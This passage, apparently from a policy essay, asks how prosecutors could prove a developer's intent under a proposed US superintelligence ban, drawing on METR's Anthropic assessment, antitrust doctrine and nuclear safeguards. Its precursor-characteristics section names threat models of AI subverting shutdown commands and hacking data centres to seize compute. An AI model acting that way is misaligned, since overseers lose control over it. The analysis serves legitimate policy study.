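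No court has decided what the notes meant, even after discovery, a trial and testimony from the man who wrote them. Time limits could also defeat a prosecution under a ban. Federal prosecutors generally have five years from when a crime is complete to bring charges, and courts are reluctant to treat a crime as continuing unless Congress clearly meant it to be. A drafter could avoid a dispute over this by stating in the ban that the crime of development continues for as long as the project does.

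Delay also weakens the evidence. Brockman was explaining in 2026, when investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, what he had meant in 2017. His account might be accurate, but the jury had good reason to be sceptical. A company's later actions can sometimes settle such a dispute, but OpenAI's creation of a for-profit arm in March 2019, 16 months after the notes, does not. Its leaders might have planned it all along, or they might have tried to raise enough money as a nonprofit and failed.

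### From a document to a company's aim

Investigators are likely to find messages from engineers who say they are building superintelligence. One such message proves little about the company's intent, even if the law counts an employee's words against the company. The engineer may be joking, recruiting a friend or describing what he hopes his work will lead to. The message is stronger evidence if his manager agreed and gave him more chips, and weaker if the manager told him to go back to working on a customer's problem.

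Investigators can also easily mistake a draft for a decision. In his November 2017 entry, Brockman reached the "conclusion" that he and Sutskever wanted the B-corp, but he went on to rank three options, with a well-funded nonprofit second and quitting third. Quoting only the conclusion would make his personal thinking look like the company's plan. To show a decision, an investigator needs evidence of something that committed the company, such as a board vote, a signed budget or a training run that started on the proposed date.

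A rejected draft can still be useful evidence if the ban requires only recklessness. If a safety team's draft warned that the next model might automate AI research and the directors dismissed it, the draft shows that they knew about the risk, though not that they wanted this to happen.

An old document may record a genuine decision that is no longer in force. OpenAI's documents from 2017 would be weak evidence of its aims in 2027, because most of its staff will have joined since then. An investigator would have to connect the old plan to current work, for instance by showing that the same project had kept its budget and milestones under a new name.

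Project names are rarely much help in proving intent. Britain called its wartime atomic bomb project Tube Alloys because the name sounded dull. A mysterious name can mislead in the other direction. In November 2023, news reports said that some people at OpenAI thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough on the way to AGI. OpenAI later renamed it Strawberry and, in September 2024, released the result as o1, a model that paying customers could use. Q* might also have been a step towards superintelligence, but nobody could tell that from the name.

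### Whistleblowers

An insider can explain what a code name meant and say whether anyone took a draft seriously. She may also know which documents exist, which saves an investigator from guessing what to ask for. American law in 2026 protects such insiders unevenly.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the limit in S. 5493. These developers may not punish certain employees for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. The largest developers must also give those employees an anonymous way to report internally. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing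 evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who saw the roadmap while designing a training run would probably not be covered. She would be better protected under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older and more general law that covers any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of state or federal law. That law helps only if aiming for superintelligence is illegal, so a federal ban would strengthen her position considerably.

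Congress hasn't passed an equivalent for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report dangers or lawbreaking in AI development and let them seek reinstatement and back pay. Some existing federal laws would also help. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person who gives a trade secret to the government in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law, so an engineer could hand over a roadmap without being liable for stealing it. Retaliating against someone for giving the police truthful information about a federal offence is also a federal crime. But prosecutors would have to enforce that law, and it wouldn't get the engineer her job back.

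Protection from dismissal may not be enough for an engineer who would lose shares worth millions of dollars by speaking up. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. A ban could copy this, but it should probably set the reward in advance, because an investigation that stopped a project early might collect no fine, and the engineer would then get nothing.

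## Inferring aim from computing power, staff and research direction

An investigator who has no insider and few useful documents can still look at how many chips a company bought, whom it hired and which models it trained. These are hard to hide, even if the company has deleted its chats. They are useful as evidence of intent only if a company that merely wanted to sell better AI products would have acted differently.

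### Conduct that might reveal an aim

The developer can calculate the size of a training run, and so can its cloud provider if the developer rents the chips. Outsiders can make a rough estimate from a data centre's electricity supply, but they can't tell how much of the power goes into training new models rather than answering customers' questions. Ordinary commercial projects are just as large, so size alone doesn't show that a developer is trying to build superintelligence.

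The generality of a model, meaning the range of subjects and tasks its developer trains it on, might be slightly better evidence of the developer's aim. Anyone can check this after release by testing the model. But one general model can usually serve programmers, lawyers and translators more cheaply than three specialised ones, so a company has a good commercial reason to build it.

An investigator could also ask what share of a company's computing power goes to automating AI research. The company's internal scheduling records normally show which teams used which chips, whereas a cloud provider may see only the total. The percentage depends heavily on what counts as automating AI research. Suppose a company uses half of its chips to serve customers, 30% to train its next general model, 15% for its researchers' experiments and 5% to run AI agents that do research with little help. Its lawyers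 would say that it spends 5% on automating AI research. A prosecutor could say 50%, arguing that the experiments improve the agents and that the next model will power them. The company also has an innocent explanation for the 5%, since a company that sells research tools would be expected to use them itself.

Hiring is the easiest of these indicators for outsiders to follow. Companies advertise jobs, researchers update their public profiles, and the US Department of Labor publishes job titles and wages from applications to employ foreign specialists. However, a researcher who could build self-improving AI could probably also build a programming assistant, or study how to keep self-improving AI under control. Having hundreds of researchers and nobody in sales may be stronger evidence of a company's intent. Hiring will also become a worse guide if AI comes to do most of the research, because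 companies may then need fewer researchers.

Internal benchmarks, the tests a company designs for its own use, show which abilities its managers want to track. Outsiders rarely see them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 and noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's own tests of AI research ability. Anthropic had an obvious innocent reason to run those tests, which was to find out whether its models were becoming dangerous. If a ban required every developer to run such tests, having them would not help prove that a developer aimed to build superintelligence.

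It would be more suspicious if a company trained its models on tasks resembling those tests, since such training raises the ability as well as measuring it. This can still be innocent, because safety researchers sometimes train a copy of a model on dangerous tasks to find out what it could do in the wrong hands. An investigator could check whether the company then restricted access to the copy or used it to help develop the next model.

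Spending out of proportion to a company's products is visible in its accounts, though private companies usually don't publish them. The innocent explanation for such spending is that the company expects to grow. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Anthropic's grew about tenfold a year. At Anthropic's pace, revenue quadruples in a little over seven months, so a company could spend four times its current revenue on a model and reasonably hope to earn the money back. The same spending would be harder to explain after sales had stopped growing, although managers sometimes keep funding failing projects.

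Finally, a company might ignore a narrower design that would serve its stated use. Suppose it says it is training an enormous general model to predict the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2, a specialised system from DeepMind, already does this very well, and DeepMind said training it took the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors running for a few weeks. The company would have to explain why it needed a much larger general model. Independent experts could make the comparison without seeing internal documents, as long as the stated use was specific.

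The company's best answer would be that general models sometimes beat specialised ones at the tasks the specialised ones were built for. In 2023 Bloomberg trained a model largely on financial documents, and other researchers soon found that GPT-4 did better on several financial tasks. Most leading developers also avoid the problem by stating a very broad use, such as an assistant for everything, which no narrow design would serve.

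### Measurements of AI doing AI research

Companies have published more numbers about the automation of AI research than about the other indicators. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it takes direct evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases of such evidence.

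Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which the company announced in September 2026, is one of these releases. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development is work that its model Claude "leads". The estimate was under 1% in February and 26% in August. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. The percentage also doesn't show how much that work contributed to the next model, because it could be the most important part of the research or the most routine.

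In September, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes its claim to be "making strong progress". The intern's tasks are probably the easiest part of research to automate, because people have already decided what is worth doing.

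If Congress banned recursive self-improvement, a prosecutor could quote the March 2028 target as a dated plan to do something very close to what the law forbade. The target would be weaker evidence under a ban on superintelligence, because a system could be an excellent AI researcher and still be worse than people in most other domains.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most useful of these measurements because an outsider made it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, where it interviewed staff and had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It tracked the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before,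 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate, which allows for more kinds of uncertainty, was that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI but called that share very uncertain. Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the old rate, and if the causes simply add up, the rate without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

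Infobae also reports several limitations that METR acknowledged. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. The estimate could also be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress.

Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving other companies a roadmap for going faster. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from rivals, but it wouldn't stop a grand jury from demanding them.

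Other measurements of the same company give very different results. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, pointed out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He still concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming a line of code is worth as much as before.

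In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already objected to the sample size and question framing of the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. In its own survey of AI users, METR (2026) separated gains in speed from gains in value. An engineer who spends an hour building a dashboard that would have taken 40 hours is 40 times as fast, but her employer gains very little if nobody needed the dashboard.

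A prosecutor could cite a METR report to tell a jury that AI had made Anthropic's staff 12 times as productive, and the defence could cite the same report to say that the company might be progressing only 1.3 times as fast as before.

Neither figure proves much about what Anthropic wants. A company that only hoped to sell office software would also want to do its research twice as fast. Anthropic has described such a future, in which efficiency keeps improving, people still control the direction, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself on this path, and not yet in its other scenario of full recursive self-improvement. METR's report covered only Anthropic, so a court couldn't use it to decide whether doubling was unusual in the industry.

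The measurements, like Anthropic's November warning to investors, are much better evidence of what the company knows. But experts may disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic said in the warning that no current model had reached the level of acceleration defined in its own policy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying a few days later that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

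### The precursor characteristics in S. 5493

S. 5493 lists six warning signs, the "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which describe what an AI system can do rather than how its developer behaves. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Schlangen, in Reason, identifies another, the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors' descriptions of the bill suggest that it also targets weapons design and resistance to shutdown. In the release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted, Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" the capacity to develop biochemical weapons. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands".

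These abilities are dangerous for different reasons, and some are weak evidence that a project is heading for superintelligence. A model that can design a new virus could kill a great many people without being closer to designing its own successor. Hacking is a more plausible step towards superintelligence, because a system that can break into data centres might be able to take the computing power it needs to improve. The ability to automate AI research has the clearest connection to superintelligence, and it is also the one the industry is most openly trying to build.

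Schlangen uses the sponsors' own account of what today's models can do to argue that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. He adds that, whatever counts as "greatly" accelerating research, the bill does not qualify the word "automate" in this way.

A court would give more weight to the bill's text than to a press release, and the text has at least two readings. If automating "the process" of AI research means doing all of it, current systems don't qualify, since METR was told that research at Anthropic advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions. If it means doing some of the tasks, almost any programming assistant qualifies. "Greatly accelerate" is also hard to apply, because METR measured the progress of a whole company, with its own staff, chips and several models, whereas the bill's test is the capacity of a system. The same model might double the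 pace of research at Anthropic and hardly affect it at a university with few chips.

The sponsors' best reply is that a precautionary rule is supposed to cover systems already in use. Casar wants to halt these capabilities now, and according to Common Dreams, he stresses that the bill targets recursive self-improvement. When reporters raised the charge of alarmism, Sanders said he would rather be an alarmist than "asleep at the wheel". If AI that can do AI research might lead quickly to AI that nobody can control, a list that excluded every existing system could take effect too late. On this view, Schlangen describes the policy accurately but disagrees with it.

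The reply is a reasonable defence of the bill as a pause, but it also means that the list can't help identify superintelligence projects. If every leading developer has a model with a listed trait, the trait doesn't distinguish a developer aiming at superintelligence from the others. Prosecutors would have to choose whom to charge, and they might well charge the company whose intentions looked worst. Evidence of aim would then still matter a great deal, but no jury would have to find that the company had that aim.

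Congress has defined banned products by lists of characteristics before. The assault weapons ban of 1994 covered a semiautomatic rifle with a detachable magazine if it also had at least two of five features, such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. Manufacturers removed features and kept selling similar rifles until the ban expired in 2004. S. 5493 is stricter, since one trait is enough. Companies could still train a model to refuse requests for help with AI research or hacking, and then argue that it no longer displayed the trait. A prosecutor would reply that the model still had the ability. Removing it altogether might make the model worse at ordinary programming.

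Some supporters of a ban on superintelligence also treat precursors separately, including ControlAI, the campaign group behind the British draft bill. Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* describes a ban on new data centres as a blunt way of regulating a precursor, and warns that AI companies could find other ways to reach superintelligence. The bill's six traits could have the same weakness if someone reached superintelligence by a route the drafters hadn't thought of.

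### Indicators that separate the two kinds of company

Most of the conduct described above is evidence that a company is capable and ambitious. Several examples at one company are weaker evidence of intent than they might seem, because large companies tend to do all of these things. A commercial developer and a superintelligence project would probably look alike until the project had a model good enough to do much of the research itself. The company would then have to decide how much of that model's time to sell and how much to use for building a better one.

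The best indicator of a company's aim is probably how it uses its strongest unreleased models. Chips running AI systems that do research can't serve customers at the same time, so a company that repeatedly turns away paying customers to keep those systems running is giving up revenue. It might be doing this to develop its next product, but that explanation would become less convincing if the product never went on sale and the company used each new model mainly to build another.

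Unreleased models alone don't prove intent to build superintelligence. The Indian Express reports that METR identified three at Anthropic, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Companies normally take a few months to test a model before releasing it. A company that took safety seriously might wait longer, and Amodei had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. A cautious company and a secretive one could both have a powerful unreleased model. An investigator would need records of what each model did in the meantime, because running experiments for a successor suggests something quite different from undergoing safety tests.

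Training a model on AI research tasks that no customer would pay for is the next most useful indicator, especially if the company then uses the model for research. In the few cases where a company has named a specific use, its neglect of narrower designs is also a useful indicator. Hiring and the size of training runs are much weaker indicators.

Outsiders can see the weak indicators far more easily than the strong ones. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos models. Anthropic's published estimate of its own acceleration was 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

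A regulator could deal with this by placing its own staff inside the companies, with access to scheduling records and unreleased models. Anthropic has promised to accept embedded outside evaluators, and McCandlish argues that reviewers with more access understand more. But a company that invites its reviewers can also limit what they see and publish, as Anthropic did with METR. A ban would therefore have to give inspectors legal rights of access and publication.

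The inspectors might have little time to act on what they found. CSET warns that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the following 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. It also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions to the research would soon play a larger role.

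## What antitrust cases show about proving intent

American judges have long had to distinguish ordinary ambition from a forbidden aim in antitrust cases. The Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law since 1890, makes it an offence to monopolise a market or attempt to. But a company may lawfully try to beat all its rivals, and may win the whole market with a better product. A price cut looks the same whether the company wants more customers or wants to bankrupt its competitors and charge far more afterwards.

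### Attempted monopolisation

Intent matters most when a company doesn't yet have a monopoly. *Attempt to Monopolize and Conspiracy to Monopolize* traces the attempt offence to *Swift & Co. v. United States* (1905). In that case, meat companies with about 60% of the trade argued that several of their acts were lawful whatever their intent. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that when acts can't produce a monopoly by themselves, the intent to go on and produce one is what makes a monopoly dangerously probable. A training run that falls short of superintelligence is similar, because the danger depends partly on what the company means to do next.

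The modern test comes from Justice White (1993), in *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan*. Shirley and Larry McQuillan distributed products made of sorbothane, a shock-absorbing polymer, and were designing a horseshoe pad with it. The manufacturer told them they could keep the horse business only if they stopped selling its athletic shoe inserts. The co-owner of a rival distributor, whose father ran the manufacturer, told Shirley McQuillan that she would be "looking for work" if she didn't make a deal with him. She refused, the manufacturer cut off supplies, and the McQuillans' business failed. A jury awarded them $1.7 million, which the trial court tripled. The appeals court upheld the verdict, reasoning that the jury could infer from the unfair conduct both that the defendants wanted a monopoly and that they were dangerously likely to get one.

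The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, in an opinion by Justice White. To establish attempted monopolisation, a plaintiff has to prove predatory or anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolise, and a dangerous probability of success. Unfair conduct may be enough to prove the intent, but a court can't find a dangerous probability of success without examining the market and the defendant's power in it. The McQuillans had won without having to show that sorbothane inserts were a market of their own, or that anyone could control it.

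The elements of attempted monopolisation were unusually clear in *United States v. American Airlines* (1984). In a 1982 phone call, American's president, Robert Crandall, urged the head of Braniff, a rival airline, to raise fares by 20% and promised to raise American's the next morning. Braniff's chief, who had recorded the call, refused. The two airlines together carried about 90% of passengers on non-stop flights between Dallas–Fort Worth and eight major cities, so his agreement would have given them a monopoly on those routes almost at once. An appeals court held that the government could sue. Crandall's words were strong evidence because making the offer was itself the forbidden act. An AI executive who told his staff to build superintelligence, by contrast, would still have years of uncertain research ahead of him.

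### Why judges came to distrust evidence of intent

In 1945 Judge Learned Hand ruled for the government in its monopoly case against Alcoa, which made more than 90% of the new aluminium ingot sold in the United States. Much of the trial record concerned whether Alcoa had meant to shut out competitors through dealings that looked innocent, but Hand did not settle that question. He saw no sense in requiring proof of specific intent when Alcoa already had a monopoly, since "no monopolist monopolizes unconscious of what he is doing". It was enough that Alcoa had kept expanding its capacity before anyone else could enter the business. He would have excused a company that had a monopoly thrust upon it, for instance because it was the only one skilful enough to survive.

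Hand still required proof of specific intent in cases against companies that did not yet have a monopoly, and a developer working toward superintelligence would be in a similar position. His reasoning about capacity would count against AI companies, which routinely build data centres before they have the customers to fill them. Later decisions were more tolerant of such expansion. In 1980 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) dismissed an antitrust complaint that DuPont had expanded its titanium dioxide plants to keep competitors out. The company's internal plans showed that it sought a dominant share, but the FTC accepted that DuPont was exploiting a real cost advantage.

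Judge Frank Easterbrook went much further than Hand in *A.A. Poultry Farms, Inc. v. Rose Acre Farms, Inc.* (1989). Seven egg processors had sued Rose Acre, an Indiana company that had more than doubled in size by selling cheaply to supermarkets. Its president had told one of them, "We are going to run you out of the egg business". Its treasurer had said production costs had nothing to do with the price of its eggs. A jury awarded the rivals $9.3 million in damages before tripling, but the trial judge overturned the verdict, and Easterbrook's appeals court agreed.

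Easterbrook argued that any company that takes customers from its rivals means to hurt them, so hostile words don't show whether a company is a predator or a healthy competitor. Juries can also misread what executives say. The processors treated the treasurer's remark as conclusive evidence of predation, but Easterbrook pointed out that a seller in a competitive market has to take the going price whatever its costs, while a predator would watch its costs closely. An engineer's message about "closing the loop" could similarly mislead a jury if he was only automating a software test.

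He also thought it was better to ask whether the seller could later raise its prices enough to recover its losses, since selling below cost pays only if it can. Rose Acre could not, because it had about 1% of national production and other producers were expanding. Low prices that never lead to high ones benefit customers, whatever the seller wanted. Easterbrook therefore held that intent was irrelevant to predatory pricing claims under the Sherman Act, though he acknowledged that some other appeals courts disagreed.

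The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the DC Circuit, took a middle position in *United States v. Microsoft* (2001). It said it would judge Microsoft's conduct by its effect, and that evidence of intent was relevant only if it helped the judges understand the likely effect. Microsoft had offered programmers tools for Java, a language designed to let one program run on many operating systems, without telling them that programs made with the tools might run properly only on Windows. An internal document described a plan to "kill cross-platform Java". The court used documents like this to find that Microsoft had meant to deceive the programmers and had expected the deception to work.

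The same court reversed a finding that Microsoft had attempted to monopolise the web browser market. The government hadn't properly defined that market or shown that it would be hard for competitors to enter, and evidence of Microsoft's intent couldn't make up for those failures.

### The case for reading the documents

Defenders of intent evidence can cite Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1918 that knowing a defendant's intent may help a court "to interpret facts and to predict consequences". Managers usually know their market better than a judge does, and they risk money on their forecasts. If a company pays a very high price for a small rival because its managers expect to lose customers to it, their forecast may be more reliable than an economist's reconstruction years later. The law professor Marina Lao argued more broadly in *Reclaiming a Role for Intent Evidence in Monopolization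 Analysis* (2004) that such evidence can help courts judge ambiguous conduct and test the justifications companies offer for it.

One can share Easterbrook's worry about juries without accepting his rule. *Predatory Pricing and the Meaning of Intent* (1993), a reply by economists, agreed that a desire to harm competitors looks just like a desire to compete, but noted that he had gone further by excluding intent altogether. One alternative is to infer intent only from conduct. A 2008 U.S. Department of Justice report, withdrawn the next year, quoted a treatise that would accept "objective intent", shown by the use of prohibited means, as sufficient in attempt cases. That works where the law already prohibits the means, such as lying to programmers, but training a large model is a prohibited means only if the ban makes it one.

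European judges have used intent to settle doubtful cases. EU law (Article 102 TFEU) forbids companies to abuse a dominant position. In *AKZO v Commission* (1991), the Court of Justice treated a dominant company's prices as abusive if they were below average variable cost, which counts only the costs that change with output. Prices above average variable cost but below average total cost were abusive only if they were part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. The blog Chilling Competition (2012) warns that regulators enforcing Article 102 sometimes read too much into documents.

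A superintelligence ban could do something similar with computing power. It could allow small training runs, forbid the very largest, and make the legality of those in between depend on the developer's aim. Drafters would have to justify two thresholds instead of one, but prosecutors would have to prove intent much less often.

### FTC v. Meta

The FTC's case against Meta tested how much a chief executive's words can prove. The agency sued in December 2020, alleging that Facebook, now Meta, had kept a monopoly in social networking by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Its complaint quoted a 2008 email in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote, "It is better to buy than compete." An antitrust professor writing in The Conversation had never seen a plaintiff rely so heavily on a chief executive's words.

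The most damaging exchange took place on 28 February 2012, when Zuckerberg discussed possible purchases with his finance chief, David Ebersman. According to MLex, Ebersman called neutralising a potential competitor a "bad reason" for a deal, because another competitor would appear immediately. Bloomberg Government's *Zuckerberg Defends Strategy Behind Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* reports Zuckerberg's reply that it was one of his reasons. The FTC's trial slides quote him as adding that "what we're really buying is time", since later competitors would struggle to attract users.

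Forty-five minutes later, Zuckerberg sent a follow-up saying that he hadn't meant to suggest buying companies to stop them competing. The Pixel Envy blog post *To Be Clear, Instagram Was Acquired to Eliminate a Competitor* argues that he wrote it for whoever might later find the thread, a habit that antitrust lawyers try to teach. That seems likely, though he may have been correcting a careless sentence.

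At the trial in April 2025, Zuckerberg said that the FTC's lawyer "mischaracterizes what the email was", according to Fortune (2025). He said Facebook had been building its own camera app and he thought Instagram's was better. This motive and the one in the email could both be genuine. The *Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Findings of Fact* (2025) called the camera explanation a pretext. It also rejected Meta's claim that the emails were preliminary, saying that they were written after the purchase or only days before it. One email, sent three days before the deal, justified the high price by calling Instagram "pretty threatening". But the February exchange came nearly six weeks before the deal, so it is weaker evidence of why Zuckerberg bought the company.

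On 18 November 2025, U.S. District Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* without deciding why Zuckerberg bought Instagram. The FTC sought an injunction under a statute that applies when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so Boasberg held that it had to prove that Meta currently had a monopoly, whether or not it had one in 2012. He found that Meta competed with TikTok and YouTube and had about 30% of the time people spent on these apps. Even without YouTube, Meta's share was 54% and falling, and he cited an appeals court's observation that the Supreme Court had never found monopoly power below 75%.

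Boasberg cited the February 2012 exchange, but on the side issue of whether a social network needs many users to succeed. He relied heavily on other internal documents to decide whom Meta competed with, and found business records about TikTok more persuasive than executives' testimony because staff hadn't written them for a lawsuit. His ruling supports the case for having judges read company documents, although he didn't use them to judge Meta's motives.

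The FTC appealed in January 2026. In Gulf News' *Monopoly case*, an unnamed official called it a "fundamental error" to consider only Meta's position at the time of trial. In October, the agency was still urging the appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

### What a superintelligence ban could borrow

The most useful idea in *Spectrum Sports* is that intent alone isn't enough. A ban could also require prosecutors to prove specific conduct, such as using a powerful unreleased model mainly to build its successor, or hiding a training run from inspectors. Otherwise a jury might convict the company with the most boastful emails, which is roughly what Easterbrook thought had happened to Rose Acre.

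Requiring a dangerous probability of success would also protect people who pose no threat. An enthusiast who had written a manifesto and rented a few chips would have the forbidden intent but no realistic chance of building superintelligence. A company that expected to need a century to build it would be protected for the same reason.

Antitrust courts can use market shares to estimate how likely an attempt to monopolize was to succeed. In *M&M Medical Supplies v. Pleasant Valley Hospital* (1992), a federal appeals court said that judges should presumptively reject attempted monopolization claims against companies with less than 30% of the market, and usually reject them between 30% and 50%. There is no comparable figure for superintelligence. Computing power is the obvious candidate, but nobody knows how much superintelligence requires because nobody has built it. A trial would probably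 turn into a dispute between experts over AI timelines, and a company whose executives had plainly stated the forbidden aim might win because its experts were more convincing.

*FTC v. Meta* also shows why the wording of a regulator's powers matters. If Congress let the new AI department act only against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the ban, the department could stop a current training run but might have no remedy once the company changed its plans. It would need a separate power to seek penalties for past violations.

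### Where the comparison breaks down

Easterbrook could ignore intent partly because a company that tries predatory pricing and fails loses money, while its customers get cheap eggs. An AI company that tries to build superintelligence and fails may still end up with an excellent product to sell, so failure wouldn't discourage it from trying again. Success might also be impossible to reverse. A court can break up a monopoly, but the sponsors of S. 5493 fear a system that could overthrow the government. A drafter who shared that fear would want the law to treat a much lower probability of success as dangerous than an antitrust court would.

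Antitrust courts can usually look at prices, output or lost customers, and the DC Circuit uses evidence of intent to help interpret these effects. A superintelligence ban has to work before the harm occurs, so a company's documents would have to support a prediction by themselves. Their value as evidence depends on what their authors know. Egg sellers understand the egg market, and AI researchers can often tell roughly what their next model will do. The researchers' forecasts of superintelligence deserve less trust because nobody has built it. Documents would therefore be better evidence that a company expected a precursor characteristic, such as the ability to automate AI research, than that it was close to superintelligence.

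Antitrust regulators routinely act against mergers before any harm occurs, and they don't have to prove intent. The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", and courts can presume that effect if the combined company would have too large a share of the market. This avoids arguments about motives, but it can miss a threat that doesn't yet show up in market figures. The FTC reviewed Facebook's purchase of Instagram under the merger rules in 2012 and allowed it. Instagram then had 13 employees and no revenue, but Zuckerberg's emails show that he already saw it as a threat.

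## What weapons inspectors infer from dual-use activity

Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but the same centrifuges can enrich it for power stations or bombs. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. A country that has reached 5% has already done most of the enrichment work needed to reach 90%, whether or not its government wants a bomb.

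### The Foster criteria

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states. Under Article II, all other members promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. Article IV recognises every member's right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) points out that the treaty doesn't define "manufacture", so it's unclear how close a country may come to building a bomb.

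William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought a complete definition of non-compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty was impossible. But he told senators in July 1968 that facts indicating that the purpose of an activity was to acquire a nuclear explosive "would tend to show non-compliance" (reprinted in Kerr, 2009, *Iran's Nuclear Program*). His examples were building a prototype and making components that could only be relevant to a nuclear explosive. He also listed work that wouldn't in itself break the treaty if the country accepted international inspection, including enriching uranium for a peaceful programme and studying plutonium metal for power reactors.

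Foster's examples are easy cases because the purpose of a prototype bomb is clear without evidence of what officials privately intended. In 2005 the US State Department tried to apply his criteria to the harder case of Iran. Its report listed five warning signs: undeclared facilities, purchases through front companies or with false paperwork, more security than a civilian site needs, a pattern of deceiving inspectors, and a programme that makes little sense for peaceful purposes but a lot of sense for weapons. The department concluded that Iran had broken Article II. Kerr notes that some experts don't accept that a country's apparent intentions can establish a violation.

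Some of these signs, such as tight security, would be poor evidence of intent in AI. Developers guard their models closely because rivals and foreign spies want to steal them, and many people who worry about superintelligence want security to be tighter.

Inferring a purpose from equipment can also go wrong. In 2001 Iraq tried to import thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges, while engineers at the US Department of Energy thought they were probably for artillery rockets. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations in February 2003 that Iraq had ordered the tubes to much finer tolerances than American rockets needed, which he found odd. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that the tubes had been for rockets. An investigator who finds that an AI company has built a far larger model than its stated use requires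 should consider that its engineers may have asked for more than they needed.

Nobody has the job of applying the Foster criteria. The NPT has no procedure for deciding whether a member has violated it, and according to Kerr, the UN Security Council had never declared Iran in violation. Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, said in 2005 that the agency had no mandate "to look for every computer study on weaponization" and was only supposed to make sure that countries declare all their nuclear material.

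### Material diverted "for purposes unknown"

The IAEA's inspections, known as safeguards, follow a model agreement from the early 1970s called INFCIRC/153. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, paragraph 28 sets the inspections' objective as detecting in time the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material from peaceful activities for use in nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown".

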